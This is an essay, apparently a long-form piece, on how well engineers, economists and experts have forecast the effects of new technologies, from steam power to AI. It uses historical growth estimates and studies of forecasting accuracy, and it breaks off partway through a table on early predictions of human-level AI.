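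Charles Babbage came closest to expecting lasting growth. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he argued that knowledge does not run out in the way land does, because each discovery makes it easier to find others. He accepted that coal might run out, but suggested that people could then get power from the tides or from the heat under Iceland. Babbage is hard to call an outsider, though, because he was a mathematician who had spent about ten years trying to build a calculating machine and had toured factories in Britain and abroad to see how they worked.

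William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when the Industrial Revolution was already plain to see. He saw that more efficient engines would lead the country to burn more coal, because people would find more uses for steam. He calculated that if coal use kept growing at its recent rate of 3.5% a year, it would rise from about 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961. He argued that British mines could never supply this much, so the country's growth would have to slow.

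Jevons's projection implied about 467 million tons of coal for 1911, far above the peak output of 287 million in 1913. He was right that coal output could not keep growing at the old rate, but he wrongly treated coal as the limit on Britain's wealth, as Smith had done with land. Britain kept getting richer after coal output peaked, partly by using oil, which Jevons had not expected to replace coal.

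Most people who recognised the Industrial Revolution did so late. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that steam and cotton machinery had caused an industrial revolution whose importance was "only now beginning to be recognized" (quoted in Nuvolari 2004, *The Making of Steam Power Technology*). Carnot, who studied engines, had written of a coming revolution in 1824.

### How long steam's effect stayed small

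Later measurements make the low expectations look less foolish. In 1978 the economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain with water and wind power in 1800 would have cost only 0.2% of national income (Bottomley 2024, *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*). Economists call this a social saving, meaning the extra cost of producing the same things with the next best method. The figure includes Newcomen's engines as well as Watt's, so Watt's improvements can account for only part of it.

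Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to growth in output per worker. He counted two effects. One came from giving each worker more steam power, and he calculated it by multiplying the growth in horsepower per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned. Between 1760 and 1800 horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but engines earned only about 0.1% of national income, so this added just 0.004 percentage points a year. The other effect came from steam power getting cheaper, which added another 0.005 points. He did similar sums for railways. The results, in percentage points a year, were:

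| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

On these figures, steam raised output per worker by less than 1% between 1780 and 1830, then by about 12% over the next forty years. Someone who predicted in 1780 that little would change for fifty years would have been roughly right about steam's effect on growth, but the same forecast made in 1830 would have been wrong.

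The forecaster of 1780 would also have been wrong about Britain as a whole. Crafts estimates that total output grew 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780 and 1.7% a year between 1780 and 1831, fast enough to more than double the economy in fifty years. Most of this growth came from more workers and more capital, so someone who watched only the steam engine would have missed most of it.

Steam took so long to matter because water power was cheap and the early engines burned a lot of coal. Steam matched water power only in 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. Running an engine in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £20 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870. Much of the saving came from high-pressure steam, which Watt had distrusted, once makers had learned to build reliable boilers for it. In the 2004 version of his paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology*,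 Crafts dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

Bottomley thinks such estimates understate steam's importance. They rely partly on returns from factory inspectors, who missed many engines. He searched newspapers, tax records and engine makers' registers for the county of Suffolk, and found nearly three times as much steam power in use in 1870 as the inspectors had recorded. He estimates that British manufacturing had at least twice as much steam power as earlier historians thought.

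Bottomley also denies that water or wind could always have replaced steam at a price. In 1858 the small town of Bury St Edmunds wanted to pump its own water supply, which took only about eight horsepower, and its adviser reported that the river could not power the pump. This is good reason to think steam mattered more after 1850 than the table suggests. It changes little about the period before 1830, since Bottomley could find only 16 engines in all of Suffolk as late as 1837. But Suffolk was a farming county, so its engine count doesn't show how early steam spread in Lancashire.

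### Cowen and Alexander on ignorance

If both engineers and economists missed sustained growth, perhaps nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do. The economist Tyler Cowen argued this about AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He wrote that no one at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes to come, and that no one, including Sam Altman, Altman's critics and "your next door neighbor", is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such technologies. He advised "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity.

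This slightly overstates the history. Huygens listed most of a new engine's possible uses before anyone had a working one, and Ricardo saw that machines could hurt workers. But it fairly describes what people knew about long-run growth at the start of the steam age.

But Cowen does not stick to his agnosticism. In the same post he calls AI a "truly major, transformational" advance and expects the good to considerably outweigh the bad. These are forecasts of AI's effects well beyond the short term. If Cowen can have good reasons to expect large benefits, other people can have good reasons to expect large harms, and we have to compare the reasons.

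The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but that would hardly be a reason to stop worrying.

Alexander looked for a better argument that might get Cowen from uncertainty about AI to the conclusion that it is safe. One candidate is that people have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, and none of them killed everyone. But Alexander could reply that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, and each time the older species died out. Either side can choose the past cases that suit it, which LessWrong readers call "reference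 class tennis".

Listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each a 1% chance doesn't work either, because a person could make any outcome look as unlikely as they liked by adding more alternatives to the list.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a disaster unlikely. He also put the chance of extinction at 33%, a specific estimate that readers can dispute, while Cowen called it a "distant possibility" without giving a number. But Alexander was not entirely fair to Cowen, who had another reason for going ahead with AI. Cowen thought that the stable period of recent decades was ending anyway, and that no international agreement to stop AI was available. That argument may be wrong, but it doesn't infer safety from ignorance.

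Alexander also said that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But we could be totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will make everyone rich, and whether it will change very little. At most one of these can happen, so they can't each have a 50% chance. As his own point about listing scenarios shows, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and we can't work out how to divide them from ignorance alone.

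The exchange was about extinction, but the same reasoning applies to growth. Not knowing what AI will do to the economy is no reason to predict that growth will stay at about 2% a year. Historical evidence is a better argument for that forecast, since rich countries have grown at roughly that rate for a long time.

### The printing-press mechanic

Cowen distrusts everybody's forecasts, while the person who compared AI researchers to a printing-press mechanic of Gutenberg's time thinks that people with a broad knowledge of history, law, economics and war are better placed than AI researchers to understand what AI will do. But the argument includes no example of a fifteenth-century scholar who foresaw the effects of printing. Harari can describe those effects because he was born five centuries later, and explaining a past change takes a different skill from forecasting one.

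A reader commenting on the comparison suggested nuclear weapons as a better case. This reader thought game theory was a more useful background than physics for predicting the weapons' effects, and credited the Victorian novelist Wilkie Collins with first suggesting that the threat of mutual destruction might keep the peace. If so, Collins predicted well, but people remember his prediction because it seems to have come true. A fair test of novelists would also have to count their forgotten predictions.

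The comparison's own examples also weaken it. It cites Hinton as a supporter of safety measures and LeCun as an opponent of restrictions. Both are leading AI researchers, so a listener who trusted technical skill would not know which of them to believe about AI's effects.

### Announced in advance, or slow to arrive?

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Yascha Mounk writes that once the first factories had appeared in the north of England, the power of the spinning jenny and the steam engine made it obvious that the Industrial Revolution would cause mass disruption. He thinks the disruption from AI is at least as obvious today and that too many people are in denial about it.

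This is hard to reconcile with what people wrote at the time. In 1817, decades after those factories appeared, Ricardo was still predicting an end to growth. Wrigley thinks an ordinary person in the 1790s would have been astonished to learn that they were living through a revolution. Mounk compares today's calmer economists with Malthus, whose theory worked for every period up to his own and then failed. But Malthus missed the change while writing in a country that already had cotton mills and steam engines, so it can't have been very obvious. Mounk's claim is more plausible for the middle of the nineteenth century, when railways crossed the country and the hand-loom weavers had lost their living.

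Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, uses the history of steam power to forecast how quickly AI will bring change. He imagines someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 and predicted that engines would replace horses. This person would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Steam engines were too heavy for most fields, so farms had to wait for tractors with internal combustion engines. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods between the station and the customer. Crawford expects AI to bring a great deal of growth, and doesn't think rates above 10% a year are crazy, but he guesses that the change will take decades.

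Several readers replied that people had to do all the work of fitting steam into the economy, including designing the boilers, rebuilding the factories and training the workers. A capable enough AI could do much of this work itself, so one reader thought it might be more like a skilled immigrant, who can become useful within months or even weeks. That reader did not think such an AI existed yet, so the objection depends on a forecast of AI's capabilities. A capable newcomer can also face obstacles unrelated to ability. Mounk says that in medicine, strict rules and doctors' interests have kept practice much the same, even though AI now matches skilled doctors at some important tasks.

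Another reader asked which invention we should count from. Crafts counts about eighty years from Watt's engine to steam's main effect on productivity, but counting from Newcomen's engine would make it nearly 140. We can't tell from the history of steam which starting date to use for AI. Eighty years from the first electronic computers of the mid-1940s is about now, while eighty years from 2012, when a neural network's success at recognising images began the current boom, is 2092.

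The delay between a technology's introduction and its effect on growth has also become shorter. Electricity boosted American growth most about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened, and computers took even less time. Kishtainy suggests that AI may therefore affect productivity faster than earlier technologies did, though not necessarily by as much as the most optimistic forecasters expect.

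### What one case can support

The engineers' recorded mistakes about speed and use were mostly underestimates. Wood mocked speeds that locomotives reached within four years, and Smeaton did not think ordinary workmen could build Watt's engine in any number. If AI researchers make the same kind of mistake, their forecasts are too low, the opposite of what most sceptics who bring up steam want to show. But Savery and Watt, who both had engines to sell, were too optimistic, Savery about how quickly mining would grow and Watt about his wheel engine. The boldest forecasts from AI insiders today are much more like theirs than like Wood's, so we can't assume that insiders are still erring on the low side.

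Outsiders were not clearly better forecasters than insiders. Ricardo was better on workers and Babbage on knowledge, but on long-run growth the engineers said nothing and the leading economists were confidently wrong. Smith had reasoned carefully. He looked for the most similar country he could find, saw that Holland had grown rich and then slowed down, and concluded that England would do the same, as every country that had grown rich so far had done.

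Forecasters today know from the Industrial Revolution that growth can speed up and stay high for generations. They also have national income figures and methods like Crafts's for working out where growth comes from. If AI researchers use this evidence, they are in a better position than the steam engineers were on the question where the engineers did worst.

The Industrial Revolution doesn't support the largest forecasts, however. At its peak, steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Figures that Crafts reports for the United States imply that computers, software and telecoms equipment added about 1.8 points a year between 1996 and 2001. For growth to reach the 10–15% that Amodei has suggested, AI would have to add at least eight points to the usual 2%. The comparison is rough, because Crafts leaves out some indirect effects and Amodei was talking about total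 output, but eight points is more than four times what computing added. Someone who expects this can't rely on the Industrial Revolution alone and needs to explain why AI will be so different, perhaps because it could do research and invent things itself.

Steam is also only one case, and Laplace's rule of succession shows how little one case can prove. The rule estimates the chance that something will happen next time by adding one to the number of times it has happened, adding two to the number of times it could have happened, and dividing the first sum by the second. With no cases, the chance that a technology's builders will fail to foresee its effects is 1/2. After one failure in one case, it rises only to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3.

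The starting point of one half is as arbitrary as Alexander's 50%, and the rule assumes that AI belongs in the same group as steam. It also counts steam simply as a failure, although the engineers foresaw many of its uses. Even with these generous assumptions, the steam engineers' case should raise our estimate only from 50% to 67%. Nineteen failures in twenty cases would raise it to 91%, but only if whoever chose the cases didn't know how they had turned out.

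## How accurate are experts about new technology in general?

People who argue about AI forecasts also often cite three mistakes from flight and nuclear physics. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi described a chain reaction in uranium as a "remote possibility", but he ran the first one in 1942. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits causes others to split.

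All three men knew more about the technology than almost anyone else alive, and all three were too pessimistic. If experts usually make this mistake, we should expect new technology sooner than they say. But three examples aren't enough to show whether they do. To find out, we need studies that score long lists of forecasts, including the unremarkable ones.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

The philosopher Toby Ord uses these cases in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. He concludes that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have a reason to doubt that it is coming, but shouldn't "bet our lives against it".

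Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), an early writer on the dangers of AI, goes further in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that we can rarely predict the timing of a big development more than a year or two ahead, though we can sometimes say useful things about its consequences. He thinks that people who call a technology fifty years away often mean only that they can't see how to build it, and that they would feel the same if it were two years away. Rutherford had to split atoms by laboriously firing particles at them, so useful atomic energy must have seemed absurd to him. He was judging the future by his own tools, much as Walker judged locomotives by the engines of 1829. Yudkowsky adds that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else knows less than they do. His claim that we can sometimes foresee consequences better than timing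 nearly reverses the steam-engine argument, which says that builders can't foresee the consequences.

In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird agrees with much of this but thinks the three stories are weaker evidence than they seem. He found most of his reasons in Ord's footnotes.

The only evidence for Wright's forecast is a speech he gave in France in 1908. He may have misremembered or embellished what he said in 1901, or he may just have been fed up when he said it. He had not published the forecast, so nobody could have relied on it.

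When someone asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, he said "ten percent". That gave him a very poor Brier score of 0.81 on this question, but he may still have been well calibrated, since one miss is little evidence of poor calibration. Some of Aird's readers were unconvinced, and one pointed out that a listener who hears "remote possibility" will imagine something far below 10%, so the expert has still misled people. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, complained similarly at the time that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Such misunderstandings are a good reason to ask experts for numbers.

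Rutherford's remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard so much that he looked for a way to prove it wrong, and he soon thought of the chain reaction. Aird thinks this makes the mistake less surprising, because the forecast helped cause its own failure. One reader replied that the episode makes technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have known that his dismissal would start the search. The reader seems right, but Rutherford may also have been trying to hide what he saw as a possible weapon, in which case he wasn't giving an honest forecast.

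Aird's best objection is that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell chose their examples to show that experts can be wrong. They used the same few cases, probably because they had read each other or a common source. Someone who searches the whole history of technology for expert mistakes will find four good ones whether experts are right 1% of the time or 99% of the time, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often experts fail. Ord only needed to show that a leading expert's confident "no" can be wrong, and the examples do show that.

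Even hand-picked examples can provide some evidence if there were few to pick from. Most people would list aeroplanes and nuclear weapons among the twenty most important inventions of the twentieth century. If leading experts misjudged both shortly before they arrived, that is a worrying share of the list.

Examples of forecasters expecting too much are just as easy to find. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought that by 2000 people would very likely be using nuclear explosives to dig mines and generate power, and would very likely be able to hibernate for months. The economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), noted that we still don't mine the oceans or live in colonies under the sea. He thought that anyone in 1966 who had projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened.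 Electronics was the one large exception.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener published a numbered list of a hundred forecasts, which is useful because nobody can pick out only the hits or the misses. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade every one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong, and 5 if the judges couldn't imagine what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better.

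About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The judges gave some of their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes.

Getting 45% right could be a good result if the forecasts were hard, but nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they thought of the same list. Many of the innovations would have sounded outlandish at the time. But Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each item was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their average Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always saying 50%.

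Muehlhauser considers whether Kahn and Wiener meant something weaker. They wrote in the book that they were not trying to predict the future, and "very likely" is vague. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser reads this as odds between five to one against and five to one on, or a probability between about 17% and 83%. Each of the hundred innovations on the main list should then have had a chance above 83%, and even on that reading Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

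Accuracy also varied a lot by subject. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He suggests this is because the cost of computing had already been falling steadily by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend and ask what people would do with cheaper machines. That is encouraging for anyone forecasting how much computing power AI developers will have, but less helpful for forecasting what their systems will be able to do, because a trend in cost doesn't show how much computing power a given ability needs.

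### Forecasting whether and forecasting when

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), two scientists at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported a much better result. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written around the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for entirely false to 1 for entirely true. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, the same pattern Albright found.

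Other studies find much lower accuracy. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored roughly 300 technology forecasts from many fields. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with 14% of the longer ones.

Some of the gap between 76% and 14% comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if a working system existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, even if it had arrived years earlier. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. If the technology arrived in 1994, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

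Kott and Perconti graded generously in other ways too. They threw out forecasts that were too vague to grade, and a safe forecast could earn as many marks as a daring one. But they were harsh on careful forecasters, because they removed every "possibly" and "if research goes well" before grading.

Their largest omission, by their own account, is that they did not count technologies the forecasters missed. A forecaster could therefore score perfectly and still have missed the most important technology. In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent Americans to describe the world of 1992. According to *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, they expected people to travel mainly by rail and pneumatic tube, and none of them foresaw radio, television or the computer.

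The same article describes two forecasts that were right about the technology but expected it too early. In the 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that people would buy computing power like a public utility by the 1980s, about thirty years before cloud computing made this possible. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Alan Kay was about twenty years too early in his forecast for personal computers. Both forecasts would have helped a student choose what to study, but an investor could have gone bankrupt waiting for them to come true.

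Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion most often described events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, came closest to the right date. They also found that forecasters were as likely to predict events too early as too late, so correcting every expert forecast in the same direction would be a mistake.

### Experts compared with trend lines

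A follow-up study doesn't support the idea that experts are best at judging whether. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 reports, mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s, and managed to check 435 of them. All looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts covered population, energy, the economy and the environment as well as technology, and Mullins used the same 30% rule. The main results by method were:

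| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends in words | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Mullins estimated that guessing dates at random would succeed 21% of the time, so the experts did slightly worse than guessing. They were also bad at judging whether an event would happen at all. After Mullins removed the most extreme errors, only about a third of the events experts had predicted had happened, compared with about two thirds of the events predicted from measured trends.

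But this is weak evidence against experts in general, because 60 of the 61 forecasts came from a single study that RAND published in 1964. Some were also badly worded. One predicted that soldiers would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The trend forecasts came from only three reports, one of which was about city populations, which change more slowly than technology.

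Mullins concludes that every method, including asking experts, beats an uninformed guess, but the figures don't support this. The statistical test only failed to show that the experts were worse than chance, which doesn't show that they were better.

Mullins also found that forecasts about the economy succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 37% for technology. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead did about as well as ten-year ones, which seems to contradict the 14% figure from the earlier study. The longer forecasts may have done as well partly because the 30% rule allows larger errors over longer periods. A thirty-year forecast can be off by nine years and still count as a success, while a ten-year forecast can be off by only three.

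Energy costs allow a fairer test, because expert and model forecasts can be compared for the same technologies. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) examined six energy technologies whose future costs experts had estimated for earlier studies. They calculated what simple models would have predicted from the data available in various past years, then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

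Some of the models used Wright's law, which has nothing to do with Wilbur. It holds that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever made doubles:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*Q* / *Q*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *C*₀ is the cost when total output was *Q*₀, and *C* is the cost when total output is *Q*. The number *b* sets how fast the cost falls. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total output, *b* is about 0.32. After three doublings, total output is eight times as large and the cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of what it was. Other models used a version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a constant percentage each year however much the industry makes.

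The models did better than the experts. Their central estimates were closer to the real costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. Meng and colleagues found that experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the models did in forecasts for 2030. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem more widely, with the true value too often falling outside the range an expert gives.

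Both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all of the energy technologies studied. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data could not show. One of the researchers warned, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that they had studied one period and a group of related technologies. If subsidies and cheap manufacturing made solar panels cheaper than expected, they probably helped other technologies too. The study should therefore count as one more case of experts being too pessimistic, not six.

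Mullins cites an earlier study by Carbone and colleagues in which models' forecasts became less accurate after experts adjusted them.

Experts may be more useful if we ask them about a technology itself rather than its future cost. Engineers know how complicated a machine is because they work with it, but few have had much practice at predicting prices. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies too new to have a cost trend. They asked engineers how complex each part of the technology was and how much it had to be adapted to each site, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for earlier technologies of the same type. When they tested this on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with the actual costs.

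### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Two people who reviewed the records of well-known futurists formed opposite impressions. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that their record seemed fine. He relied on a scoring of old predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made. The results were mixed, but he thought they were good enough to show that forecasting the distant future is not hopeless.

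The programmer Dan Luu was much less impressed. In *Futurist predictions*, he gives the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10% for accuracy but still considers him better on the big picture than any other futurist he assessed. Most of the predictions by Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space colonies, were too far in the future to judge, but Luu thought very few of the others had come true. Luu says O'Neill relied partly on "cocktail party ideas" about the subjects of his predictions.

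Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they looked at different people. A physicist's bad predictions don't make Asimov's any worse, so both could be right about the people they considered.

How we count vague predictions can also change a score a great deal. Suppose a writer made a hundred predictions, of which 30 were clearly right, 40 were clearly wrong, and 30 were too vague to call. The writer was right 30% of the time if we count the vague ones as wrong, 43% if we leave them out, and 60% if we count them as right. Many old predictions are vague, so a single percentage means little unless we know how the scorer counted them.

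Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether anyone can say anything useful about the distant future, which requires only a modest success rate. Luu was more interested in which methods work, so he noted what each person relied on. He found that some people who were not futurists, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and Bill Gates of Microsoft, did far better than the professionals.

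This seems to favour insiders, since Yegge and Gates knew the software industry from working in it. But people remember Gates's predictions partly because they came true, as with Oliver Evans and his steam coaches.

### Does knowing the subject help?

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions made by Americans in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. People with general technical knowledge did at most slightly better than others, and people with expertise in the particular technology did no better than anyone else. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

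Wise's second finding supports part of the steam-engine argument, because it suggests that effects are harder to foresee. But people use that argument to prefer an outsider's forecast to an engineer's, and the first finding weakens that use, because if experts and non-experts predict equally well, we have no reason to prefer either. The second finding also counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that consequences can be easier to predict than dates. However, Yudkowsky meant the consequences if a technology arrived, and most of the people Wise studied were probably not making conditional predictions.

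The best-known study of expert forecasting is about politics. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends for a living. Communications of the ACM reports a total of 27,450 predictions from 284 experts. The experts beat chance on questions about the next year or so and clearly beat a group of students, but their advantage shrank towards nothing on questions three to five years ahead. Communications of the ACM therefore overstates the result when it says that they did no better than random guessing. Knowledge helped up to about the level of a careful newspaper reader, but specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields.

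How the experts thought mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between two types, hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea and are confident in it. Foxes use many smaller ideas, notice evidence against their views, and change their minds more often. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling what would happen from what would not. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own subject, perhaps because an expert who knows many facts can always find some that fit the big idea. Famous experts also tended to do worse than obscure ones.

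Even the foxes lost to simple statistical methods, which fits with what Meng and colleagues found for energy costs. Tetlock's study covered politics and economics, so it can't show directly how well physicists or programmers forecast in their own fields. But the argument about AI has hedgehogs on both sides, some who explain every result by the growth of computing power and others who dismiss every result as hype. Both will sound more convincing than someone who keeps saying that the answer depends on the circumstances.

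### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Some experts plainly do have good judgement. An experienced nurse can often tell that a baby is ill before the tests show it, and a chess master can find a strong move in seconds. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain the difference in 2009. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how people's intuitions mislead them, and Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions saved lives. They expected to disagree but ended up accepting the same two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

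- **Regular surroundings.** The signs that the expert notices must be reliably connected to what happens next. The connection doesn't have to be certain. Poker depends on luck, but the odds stay the same from one game to the next.
- **Practice with quick, clear feedback.** The expert must have made many such judgements and soon found out which were right.

A weather forecaster predicting tomorrow's rain meets both conditions, while someone predicting which government will fall in ten years meets neither. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because people can feel just as sure in a field where they have had no chance to learn.

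The conditions apply to intuition, an expert's sense of what will happen that they can't fully explain. A forecast based on a published calculation can be good even where intuition is useless, because other people can check the steps. But most AI forecasts rely a good deal on intuition, even if it is hidden in the choice of inputs.

AI researchers' intuition should be most useful for forecasting how well the best AI system will score on a particular test next year. The test has fixed questions and a scoring rule, earlier scores often follow a trend, the answer arrives within months, and researchers can practise on many such tests. But scores are only fairly regular, because a new training method can break the trend. Researchers also learn little from the results unless they write down a forecast first, since almost any result can seem obvious afterwards.

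Predicting the date of AGI is very different, because nobody has seen AGI arrive or had any feedback on predicting it, and people don't agree on what would count. Some inputs, such as the growth in computing power, are fairly regular, but no one knows from experience how much computing power is enough. An AI researcher can still give useful reasons, such as what current systems can't do and how people are trying to fix that. The researcher's sense that AGI is five years away, or thirty, deserves much less weight. The survey by Grace and colleagues showed that such estimates can shift by many years with the wording of the question.

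A forecast of what AI will do to wages in 2040 meets the conditions even less well. It depends on what AI can do by then, how many employers use it, what new jobs appear, and what governments decide to tax or forbid. An economist who makes forecasts fourteen years ahead will see only two or three results in a career. By the time each result arrives, so much else will have changed that it may be impossible to say what part AI played. An AI researcher has usually had even less practice forecasting wages, so neither can have a trained intuition about the answer.

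The economist knows how wages moved when earlier machines took over part of a job, and the researcher knows which parts of a job a machine can do now. It makes more sense to ask each of them about what they know than to ask either one for a figure for 2040. The engineers were likewise better at judging a machine's complexity than its future price.

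## Who has been right about how fast AI would improve?

Some of the first people to forecast AI were the field's founders. One of them, Herbert Simon, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

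Luke Muehlhauser (2016) read many old forecasts like these, which sceptics often quote to show that AI researchers always promise too much, in their original context. He found that the early researchers really were too optimistic, mostly between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated some of the most famous examples. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The same article contained clear errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

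Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because he went on to list jobs where people would keep an advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But Simon was explaining which jobs would be economical to automate. A machine may be able to do a job that a person can do more cheaply, so Simon may still have meant that machines would be capable of all human work.

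Other researchers were more careful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them after more than 50 years. Few people would say such machines existed by 2022, so most respondents were too optimistic, but a large minority was right.

After about 1973, experts rarely discussed the possibility that human-level AI might arrive within a few decades. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said it would take "five to 500 years". The excitement of the early 1980s was about programs for narrow jobs, such as one that configured computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. So the period in which AI researchers made their most extravagant forecasts lasted less than twenty years, and many of them learned from the failure of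 those forecasts.

### Were experts' dates any different?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the date of the prediction. They also reported that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts', which would suggest that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the date.

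That comparison rested on a mistake. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded the method behind each prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained opinion. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with this label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts', so an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding was an error.

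Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what people did for a living:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
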